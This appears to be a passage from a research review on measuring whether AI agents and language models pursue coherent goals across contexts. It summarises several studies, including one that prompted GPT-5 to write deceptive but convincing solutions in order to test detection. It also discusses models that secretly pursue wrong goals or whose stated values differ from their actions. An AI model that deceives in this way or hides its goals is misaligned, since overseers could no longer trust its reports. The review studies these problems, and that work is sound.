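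To condition on a shared observation, the experimenter shuffles records only among agents that observed the same thing, as *Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests* (2011) describes. If the observation is a continuous quantity such as temperature, exact matches may be rare, so *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) exchanges records between cases with similar values.

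These tests assume that the agents are independent. Copies from the same training run may share quirks that have nothing to do with a goal, so ten copies from each of five runs don't count as 50 independent agents. The experimenter should treat each run as one unit and shuffle whole runs. Five runs have only 120 possible orders, so the test can't provide very strong evidence.

Measuring the amount of dependence takes much more data than detecting it. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives intervals that are valid for any probabilities, as long as we know the possible actions. With four actions in each context and 50 agents, its basic 95 per cent interval covers every possible value, from 0 to 2 bits. Guaranteeing an error of less than half a bit would take about 24,000 agents. These are worst-case figures, and the paper also gives a tighter method that uses the observed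 frequencies.

### Large amounts of information

Experimenters might want to compare whole conversations or video recordings instead of single choices. These could share hundreds of bits, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can certify such a large amount from a realistic sample without further assumptions. They consider any method that produces a lower bound which is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the true distribution. With $N \geq 50$ samples, the bound will be no higher than

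$$2 \ln N + 5$$

nats at least 96 per cent of the time. For 50 agents the limit is 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits, and for a million agents it is still only 47 bits. Two choices among four actions can share at most 2 bits, so this limit doesn't affect them.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. Suppose an experimenter has 50 recordings, all different. We would expect this if there were billions of equally likely kinds of behaviour, but also if there were only 370,000. A bound that holds for every distribution has to allow for the smaller number, whose logarithm is 12.8 nats.

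One way around the limit is to reduce each recording to a few outcomes chosen in advance. Another is to give up the guarantee and estimate the information with two trained models, as McAllester and Stratos suggest. One model predicts the first variable without seeing the second, and the other predicts it from the second. The estimate is the first model's average error minus the second's. This can give realistic estimates of large amounts of information, but they may be too high or too low.

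Popular estimators without guarantees can also fail. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tested one that compares each data point with its nearest neighbours. It was reasonably accurate when mutual information was moderate, but quickly got worse as the dependence and the number of dimensions increased. In extremely high dimensions, it overestimated small values of mutual information.

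### Information within one environment

Some researchers use mutual information to study a single agent in a single environment. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for targets and measured the mutual information between states and actions. The mutual information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits over 200,000 training steps. They present detailed results from one training run and report that three others showed the same pattern.

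The increase means that the arm's situation predicted its next movement better than before. It doesn't show that a shared utility function explains the arm's behaviour in different contexts, because there was only one task. The mutual information also doesn't depend on what the arm was trying to do. If we replaced every movement with its opposite, and the arm still visited each state as often as before, the mutual information would be the same.

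In the vending machine example, a robot that wants apples presses left exactly when left delivers an apple, so the wiring and the button it presses share 1 bit of information. They also share 1 bit for a robot that wants bananas, and for one that wants apples in the kitchen and bananas in the garden, if we measure each place separately.

*Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search* (2020) gives an example from medical imaging, where a policy chooses a scanner's next measurement. A policy that picked a different measurement for each of 128 images would have 7 bits of mutual information with the images, the highest possible amount. It would still be a bad policy, because nothing ensures that the measurements suit the images.

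Harwood and colleagues prove a similar result for optimal agents. In their setting, the mutual information between an optimal policy and its environment is the same for every non-constant reward function over states, whether the agent maximises discounted total reward, total reward over a fixed period or long-run average reward. An agent that pursued a different goal in each environment would therefore score as highly as one that always pursued the same goal.

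The arm's starting figure of 0.84 bits may also be mostly estimation error. Reid and colleagues sorted the movements into 343 types and based the first estimate on 5,000 steps. They report that the trained arm visited about 27 distinct states. If the untrained arm visited a similar number, the expected bias is $26 \times 342 / 10{,}000 = 0.89$ nats, or 1.3 bits, which is more than the estimate itself. The formula is unreliable with so many combinations and so few steps, but it suggests that the arm's movements may have depended little on its state at first. After 200,000 steps, the bias is about 0.03 bits, so the true increase may be larger than the reported one.

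Reid and colleagues propose using such measurements to detect faults, which doesn't require them to reveal a goal. A follow-up by the same group, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, introduces a measure called bi-predictability:

$$P = \frac{I(S, A; S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}$$

Here $S$ is the current state, $A$ the action and $S'$ the next state. When researchers disturbed simulated running robots, for instance by changing gravity or adding noise to their sensors, monitoring $P$ and related quantities detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, compared with 44 per cent for monitoring the robots' rewards. But a high score shows only that the interaction is predictable, and a system can be predictable without pursuing anything. A double pendulum, which takes no actions and has no goals, scored 0.48 on the version of $P$ without actions,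 while the trained robots scored 0.33.

Measuring mutual information within one environment can still help identify habits. *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gui and colleagues) found that language models trained as agents can start to produce generic reasoning that has little to do with the task. The wording still varies, so measures of its diversity miss the problem, but the mutual information between the input and the reasoning can reveal it. Such a model resembles a robot that presses the left button whatever the machine delivers. High mutual information would rule out this habit, but the model could still be reasoning towards a different goal for each input.

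## Can a language model's predictions measure how well behaviours fit together?

The pointwise score needs a prior over everything an agent might want across many different conversations, which nobody can write down. A language model can serve as a substitute because its training on human text lets it estimate which behaviours tend to go together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) uses these estimates to define the coherence of a whole set of behaviours.

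### Predicting one behaviour at a time

Qiu and colleagues start with a list of contexts, such as questions, each with several possible behaviours, such as answers. An assignment $\pi$ picks one behaviour for each context. Its coherence is

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_1), \dots, \pi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

where $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the contexts and $P$ is the probability from the prior model. The model first predicts the behaviour in $s_1$ with nothing to go on, then the behaviour in $s_2$ given the first, and so on. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the behaviours. It is never positive, and values closer to 0 mean more coherence.

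The order of the contexts doesn't matter if the predictions satisfy the chain rule:

$$P(a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1) = P(a_1, a_2) = P(a_2)\,P(a_1 \mid a_2)$$

Swapping two neighbouring contexts then leaves the sum unchanged, and repeated swaps can produce any order. An observer who updates a fixed prior by Bayes' rule satisfies the chain rule exactly.

When we measure coherence with a language model, the result can depend on the order of the behaviours, although it shouldn't. We can give the model the earlier behaviours as examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or train it further on them (finetuning), but either way it receives them in some order. Suppose a model gives mustard on a burger a probability of 0.35 and then, with the mustard already given, gives ketchup on fries 0.5. If we start with the fries, it gives ketchup 0.35 and then mustard 0.6. The coherence of the same two answers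 is −2.51 bits in the first order and −2.25 bits in the second. Qiu and colleagues expect such errors to be small when the examples are well mixed, but they don't give a bound on the size of the errors. An experimenter can estimate the error by repeating the calculation in several random orders.

Coherence can also be interpreted as a description length. A code built from the model's predictions can record the whole assignment in $-\chi(\pi)$ bits, rounded up. For the robot that touches red in all ten mazes, an observer who considers both preferences equally likely and expects one mistake in ten needs 2.52 bits before rounding, while recording ten unrelated choices would take 10. The difference of 7.48 bits is the robot's pointwise score. Anyone who can run a language model can calculate this length, whereas Kosoy's measure, which also uses description lengths, is uncomputable.

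### Common answers and matching answers

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the definition with sauces. A survey asks which sauce people use on burgers and which they use on fries, and the prior gives each pair of answers this probability:

| | Mayonnaise on burger | Mustard on burger | Another sauce on burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mayonnaise on fries** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ketchup on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
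| **Another sauce on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The most popular sauces are mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, each with a probability of 0.35. Mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 on each food. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3, so its coherence is $\log_2 0.3 = -1.74$ bits, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a joint probability of 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51 bits. Choosing the likeliest answer to each question separately would therefore miss the most coherent pair.

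However, joint probability is also high for answers that are merely common. Suppose 90 per cent of people eat burgers with their hands, 90 per cent drink their coffee hot, and the two habits are unrelated. Their joint probability is 0.81, which gives a coherence of −0.30 bits, much better than mayonnaise on both. Subtracting the separate log-probabilities from the joint one removes this advantage and gives the pointwise score.

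| Answers | Coherence (bits) | Separate log-probabilities, added | Pointwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | −1.74 | −3.47 | 1.74 |
| Mustard with ketchup | −2.51 | −3.03 | 0.51 |
| Burger by hand, hot coffee | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |

Averaged over all the pairs in the survey, the pointwise score is the mutual information between the two sauces, 0.88 bits.

The subtraction reversed the result of an experiment on deception. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, and others meant to be "incorrect but convincing". They scored both kinds with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The deceptive solutions had higher separate log-probabilities, but the honest ones had higher pointwise scores. They suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits poorly with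 solutions to related problems.

They caution that they produced the deception by prompting, so the result may not carry over to deception that arises naturally. The result may also have a simpler explanation. If GPT-5 invented a new error for each problem, we wouldn't expect the errors to fit together. Solutions that all relied on the same false theorem might have scored well.

### Predicting each answer from all the others

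Internal coherence maximization, an earlier method, uses a slightly different quantity. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to train a language model on labels that it had produced itself, such as "true" or "false" for a list of claims. They looked for labels with high mutual predictability:

$$f(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_m) \text{ for all } m \neq n\big)$$

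The model now predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. With two contexts, $f$ equals the coherence plus the pointwise score. Mayonnaise on both foods gets 0, because each answer makes the other certain, and mustard with ketchup gets −2 bits.

The robot that touches red ten times has a mutual predictability of −1.52 bits and a coherence of −2.52 bits. The 1-bit difference is the information needed to learn which colour the robot prefers. Coherence includes this bit, but mutual predictability doesn't, because it predicts each choice from the other nine, which already reveal the preference. This also means that mutual predictability is not a description length, since nobody could decode a message in which reading each part required knowing all the others.

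Giving every claim the same label can also produce high mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues therefore maximise

$$\alpha f(\pi) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight, initially 50. Two different answers to a maths problem contradict each other if both are labelled "true", as do "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

The search usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ drops from 10 towards 0.01 so that the search becomes less likely to accept a lower score.

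Wen and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 models from Meta on the resulting labels and tested them on new examples.

| Task | Training examples | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 2,560 | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 2,560 | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
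| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 2,048 | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from human annotators) |

Wen and colleagues also took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as accurate as the model's own. This set worked less well than the model's labels as examples in a prompt. They suspect that the model's labels are closer to its understanding of the task, which would mean that even its mistakes follow a pattern.

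These results are weaker evidence for mutual predictability than they seem. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53 to 93 per cent of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Another method, which repeatedly reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions, closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. This method never calculated mutual predictability, though it may have increased it indirectly.

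Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method with its published code. On the Alpaca task, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent. On TruthfulQA, they found that the contradiction check used the correct labels, so it could leak information about the answers.

### Searching for coherent answers

Mutual predictability is expensive to calculate when answers can be any text, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, to look for assignments with high coherence. It repeats three steps:

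1. Pick a context at random.
2. Predict the behaviour in that context from the current behaviours in all the others. Raise each probability to the power $\beta$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Draw a new behaviour from these probabilities and replace the old one.

If the process can reach every assignment, it eventually visits each one with a frequency proportional to $2^{\beta \chi(\pi)}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the process favours coherence. In the sauces example, it visits the assignment with mayonnaise on both foods 30 per cent of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 98 per cent of the time when $\beta = 10$.

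But the search can take a very long time. If it starts from mustard with ketchup, it never finds mayonnaise on both, because it changes one sauce at a time and the prior gives mayonnaise with any other sauce a probability of 0. If we raise the probability of each such pair to 0.001, the search takes about 700 steps on average when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 10$, the chance of moving to one of these pairs is below $10^{-22}$ per step, so in practice the search never makes that move. Qiu and colleagues warn that a high $\beta$ can trap the search in this way, and they keep $\beta$ moderate.

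The researchers tested a faster version on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In each run, the model answered 100 school maths problems. Each round kept a random share of the current answers as examples and resampled the rest. Early runs sometimes converged on a narrow set of answers, so they drew about half of the new answers using the first round's examples instead.

Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, when each round kept a quarter of the answers. It rose only to 27.7 per cent when each round kept 85 per cent of them. In another experiment, accuracy on 200 problems not used in the search rose from about 30 per cent to between 38 and 40 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from the examples showing the model how to set out an answer. Meta reports 44.4 per cent for the same model on this kind of problem with a different prompt.

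### Predictable patterns that are not goals

A set of answers can be highly predictable because the answers share a style. Qiu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to run Gibbs sampling for 2,048 rounds on twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis called it "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which the effect was especially clear and that two other setups gave similar but less consistent results.

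The shared pattern can also be a bias. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had models label political statements as true or false without any correct labels to learn from. One of their methods reused the model's own predictions as examples, which needs less computation than internal coherence maximization. With this method and nearly all the others, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth, although the two were uncorrelated in the data. In another test, they added to each maths prompt a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods.

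Qiu and colleagues respond to the worry that their method could settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that a model trained on a large amount of text already gives most such falsehoods a low probability, because they conflict with so much else. They accept that the method can fail when the prior doesn't favour the truth. Their mathematical guarantee also requires some correct labels. If $N$ contexts drawn at random have correct labels, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the accuracy of an assignment on these contexts differs from its accuracy on all contexts by at most

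$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 10 percentage points for an assignment that takes 100 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 1,000. A short description makes an assignment less likely to fit the labels by luck, but without labels it guarantees nothing about accuracy.

Coherent falsehoods are less of a problem for measuring coherence, since an agent with a bad goal can be perfectly coherent. A bigger problem is that one behaviour can be predictable from another without the two agreeing. Qiu and colleagues treat a debate as Gibbs sampling with two contexts, the case for a claim and the case against it. The two arguments are coherent if each can be predicted from the other, even though they reach opposite conclusions.

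### Scoring an agent's choices

None of these experiments tested whether an agent's choices fit a single utility function. The closest is probably *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei), which applied internal coherence maximization to moral judgements. In one task, four models had to pick the more pleasant of two experiences, which is a comparison of utilities. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the human labels 60 per cent of the time on this task, compared with 86 per cent on everyday questions of right and wrong.

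Neither agreement with people nor the method's check for contradictions can establish that a model has one consistent ranking. The check compares labels two at a time, so it would accept a model whose preferences formed a cycle of three.

We could still use a language model to score an agent. We would describe each choice in words, add up the log-probabilities the model gives the choices when it sees the earlier ones, and subtract the log-probabilities it gives each choice on its own. This would give a pointwise score without needing a list of possible utility functions, and it would work for choices as varied as planning a trip and answering a complaint.

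The score would need a control, because examples with random labels also improve a model's predictions, for instance by showing which answers are allowed. With many agents, we can build a matched baseline, as before, by shuffling the choices in each context among the agents. If real agents score no higher than the shuffled ones, the examples are probably helping only with the format.

Even with this control, a high score could come from a habit or an error shared across environments. An agent that wrongly believes all mushrooms are poisonous will avoid them in every kitchen, shop and forest, as predictably as an agent that dislikes the taste. Randomising irrelevant details, as with the vending machines, can't distinguish these two agents. We would have to tell both that a mushroom is safe and see whether each one eats it.

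The language model's prior also includes patterns that no utility function could produce. Suppose an agent chooses $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$, and repeats this cycle in twenty cities. After the first few cities, a good language model will predict every choice, so the agent will get a high score. Its score would be very low under a prior over utility functions. We should therefore also calculate the Houtman-Maks index, which would stay at 2/3 no matter how many cities we added.

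## How consistent are current AI systems across contexts?

Researchers have mostly tested the consistency of current AI systems by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether one utility function fits the choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models, and several later studies build on it.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

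Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they gave a model two of these descriptions and asked which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

They then fitted a utility function with random variation. Each outcome has an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. In the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, the chance of picking $x$ over $y$ depends on how far apart the averages are, compared with their combined spread $s$:

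$$\Phi\big((m_x - m_y)/s\big), \qquad s^2 = v_x + v_y$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50 per cent if the two averages are equal and 84 per cent if the average for $x$ is higher by $s$.

The fitted utility function predicted choices left out of the fit more accurately for larger models. Preference cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) also became rarer with scale, falling below 1 per cent of random triples for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. The researchers also asked free-text questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Of these results, the last comes closest to a test across contexts, because the utilities were fitted to answers to a different kind of question.

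A model can have a low rate of cycles without having a precise ranking. Suppose it sorts the 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100, always picks the outcome in the higher tier, and chooses at random between outcomes in the same tier. A cycle can occur only when all three outcomes come from one tier, so just under 1 per cent of random triples form one. The tiers also predict about 90 per cent of the model's choices. The results therefore show that large models have at least a rough ranking of outcomes when they answer this kind of question.

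### Wording and option order

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on superficial details of the prompt. They asked questions in seven languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

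A strong correlation over many outcomes can hide large changes in particular comparisons. The study's most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The prompts asked the model to compare two statements, each saying that some number of people had been saved from a terminal illness, but didn't say that the people in the other statement would die. One reader reran the experiment with the published code, then added those deaths to each option.

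| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Wording that mentions the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the difference between them disappeared. The study's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. If that is right, the fitted function can stand, but it doesn't tell us how the model would choose if it could save only one group. The first author also accepted that the models don't have a single utility function, because letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

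Forcing a model to choose creates another problem, because it can't say that it is indifferent. When asked to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference, so they average over both orders, which counts such answers as a 50–50 split. This made the fitted utilities much more accurate for many models. However, averaging would also improve the fit if the models just had a habit of answering "A", because it cancels out that habit. The car example is better evidence for their interpretation, since GPT-4o stopped favouring "A" when one option was clearly better.

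### Choices that models have to carry out

A model that only states which outcome it prefers faces no consequences from its choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers divided 200 questions into 20 sets of ten and offered every pair within each set, 900 pairs in total. Another experiment used 720 pairs of professional tasks, from fields such as real estate and health care.

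More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Some of this correlation came from models that tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position, and it was −0.60 without six such models. For the professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after a similar exclusion, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

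Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because they count any choice that depends on position as incoherent, whatever the reason. Mazeika and colleagues would treat some of the same choices as indifference. A robot that turns left when two balloons are equally attractive can still have one utility function, but it is making a mistake if it turns left when it clearly prefers the balloon on the right. Reporting the cycle rate both with and without averaging over positions would help distinguish indifference from mistakes.

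The experiments show that larger models rank tasks fairly consistently when they have to do the tasks. The experiments don't show whether a model has the same preferences in both, because the questions and the professional tasks have no outcome in common.

### Do preferred outcomes make models work harder?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether utilities fitted to a model's choices also predict its behaviour in a different context. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including government policies and numbers of lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit.

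They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays, summaries of grant proposals and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in half of the prompts and from the bottom third in the rest. A panel of three language models, which did not see the outcomes, compared the results for 8,400 pairs of prompts. The researchers ran three other comparisons to check whether the prompts could change the quality of the writing at all.

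| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Whether a model preferred an outcome made no reliable difference to its writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but telling it to make an effort improved the writing in 25 of them. An agent that cared about the outcomes, and believed that better writing would bring them about, should have written better for the ones it preferred. A utility function over the outcomes therefore predicts the models' choices well but hardly predicts their effort.

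Readers of *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the same study, suggested two ways to reconcile these results. The models may already write as well as they can, or they may realise that the competition is fake. The first explanation fits poorly with the large effect of the effort instructions. The post's author objected to the second because harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the quality of the writing, and because the models' written reasoning seldom expressed suspicion. This objection is not decisive, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training could affect the writing even if a model doubted that the competition was real.

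Another reader pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models' reported motivation for tasks matched the tasks they chose. The post's author replied that a model that says it would like to do a task may be predicting that it will do the task well. The results are compatible, since one study varied the task and the other varied only its consequences. Zhou and Ackerman also describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences measured in one context therefore seem to carry over to other choices more than to effort.

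### Stated goals and actual decisions

Several studies ask models about their principles, then compare the answers with what the models choose in concrete situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then puts the model in control of a runaway trolley. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the stated and revealed preferences differed substantially. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley is hypothetical too, so both answers are stated preferences. The comparison still tests whether a model applies the same principle to general and specific questions, but not whether it acts on that principle.

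In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical diagnosis, where a model's choice depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences. They asked four models, including two versions of GPT-5, how likely a patient was to have a condition. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They used these answers to estimate how heavily each model weighed a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

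Suppose a model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option. It should then diagnose the illness whenever it puts the probability above 20 per cent. If it gives a probability of 30 per cent but rules the illness out, that decision is inconsistent with its others. Yamin and colleagues score consistency as the percentage of decisions that are optimal given the model's stated probabilities and its estimated penalty for each outcome. This resembles the Houtman-Maks index, although they choose the penalties that make the decisions most probable rather than those that explain the largest number of them.

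The researchers found that many models were fairly consistent, but all of them struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions or to adopt different costs on request. The costs estimated from the models' decisions described their behaviour much better than the costs they stated. So a model can make fairly coherent decisions and still describe its goals wrongly. Because this method measures beliefs separately, it is less likely to mistake a false belief for a change of preference. But the researchers fitted a set of costs for each medical problem, so a high score doesn't show that a model weighs errors the same way for different diseases.

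A gap between words and actions would matter more in dangerous situations. For example, a model might say, when asked, that attacking a stranger's software project would be harmful, but still attack one during a task.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

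$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, $\text{variance}/\text{error}$, with both summed over all tasks. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to AI safety.

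Errors were more variable when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take more reasoning. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models, and averaging several answers reduced it more.

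Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so larger networks learned what to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably. In a summary of the work, they call the overall relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

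### Does variance measure coherence?

If a model passes a software test with probability $p$, its average error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which gives $p$, so on a single test it equals the pass rate. A model that passes the test nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes it once in ten has 0.1.

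Error-incoherence can rank the more coherent of two agents as the less coherent one. Suppose the experimenter wants robots to touch red balloons. The first robot prefers red in every maze but slips one time in ten. The second always touches red in half of the mazes and always touches blue in the other half. The first robot has an error-incoherence of 0.9, although a single utility function explains nearly all its behaviour. The second scores 0 because it repeats the same mistakes, even though no preference between the colours explains what it does in all the mazes.

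RobertM raised a similar objection in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. Under the paper's measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and a highly capable model with a tiny error can count as very incoherent if most of that error is variance. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably, so a perfect player would appear incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

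A co-author of the paper replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that the team hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within one attempt are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". According to another reply, the measure is relevant to safety because a system that secretly pursues the wrong goal should cause the same bad result repeatedly, so its errors would be mostly bias. If errors are mostly variance, the reply argued, harmful behaviour is less likely to add up over time. This argument is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task, but the experiments don't show whether a model's consistent errors on different tasks serve the same goal.

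One commenter on RobertM's post called the finding about longer reasoning trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks. That doesn't fully explain the finding, because failing a single test more often lowers the score. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better explanation, that for many questions a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. Errors would then vary more after long reasoning because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

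The study's only evidence on whether behaviour serves a single utility function is an earlier survey of people's judgements. Six people ranked 60 AI models, humans, other organisms and organisations by how well one fixed utility function could explain their behaviour, and five other people ranked the same list by intelligence. The entities that the second group ranked as more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the first group. The survey records only a few people's opinions, and respondents may have found simple goals easier to recognise than complicated ones.

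### The smallest direct study

None of these measurements is the mutual information or total correlation between a model's choices in different contexts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related gap in existing studies, which typically estimate preferences within one task or measure preferences without testing whether they explain behaviour in strategically different environments.

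Well-known models would be poor subjects for a study of mutual information because their preferences are too similar. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities converge as the models become more capable. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the median correlation between two models' preferences for types of question was about 0.79. An experimenter could instead fine-tune 60 copies of one small open model, each in a separate training run, to rank three outcomes, such as small donations to a school, a hospital and an animal shelter. Ten copies would learn each of the six possible rankings.

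Each copy would then make six choices, three in each of two contexts that its training did not include. In the first, the experimenter asks which donation it would prefer from each of three pairs. In the second, the copy works as an agent that handles payments and has to send one donation from each pair. The outcomes are the same in both contexts, and the three choices in either context can reveal a cycle in the copy's preferences. As with the vending machines, the experimenter randomises the order of the options and the account names separately for each copy.

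The total correlation of the six choices is the sum of the total correlation within each of the two contexts and the mutual information between the copy's three choices in one context and its three choices in the other. We can calculate the values that different populations would produce.

| Population | Bits within each context | Bits between contexts | Total bits | Same choice in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
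| Same ranking in both, no mistakes | 0.415 | 2.585 | 3.415 | 100% |
| Same ranking in both, one mistake in ten | 0.12 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 82% |
| Unrelated rankings in the two contexts | 0.415 | 0 | 0.83 | 50% |
| Opposite rankings in the two contexts | 0.415 | 2.585 | 3.415 | 0% |
| Coin flips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The third row shows why the total isn't enough. The copies in that row are perfectly consistent within each context, which produces 0.83 bits, but none of their preferences carry over to other contexts. The fourth row shows why the experimenter also needs the rate of agreement.

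For a baseline, the experimenter shuffles the payment records among the copies, keeping each copy's three payment choices together. With 60 copies, the simple estimate of the information shared between contexts would be about 0.6 bits too high if the true value were 0. Subtracting the average estimate across several hundred shuffles roughly corrects for this.

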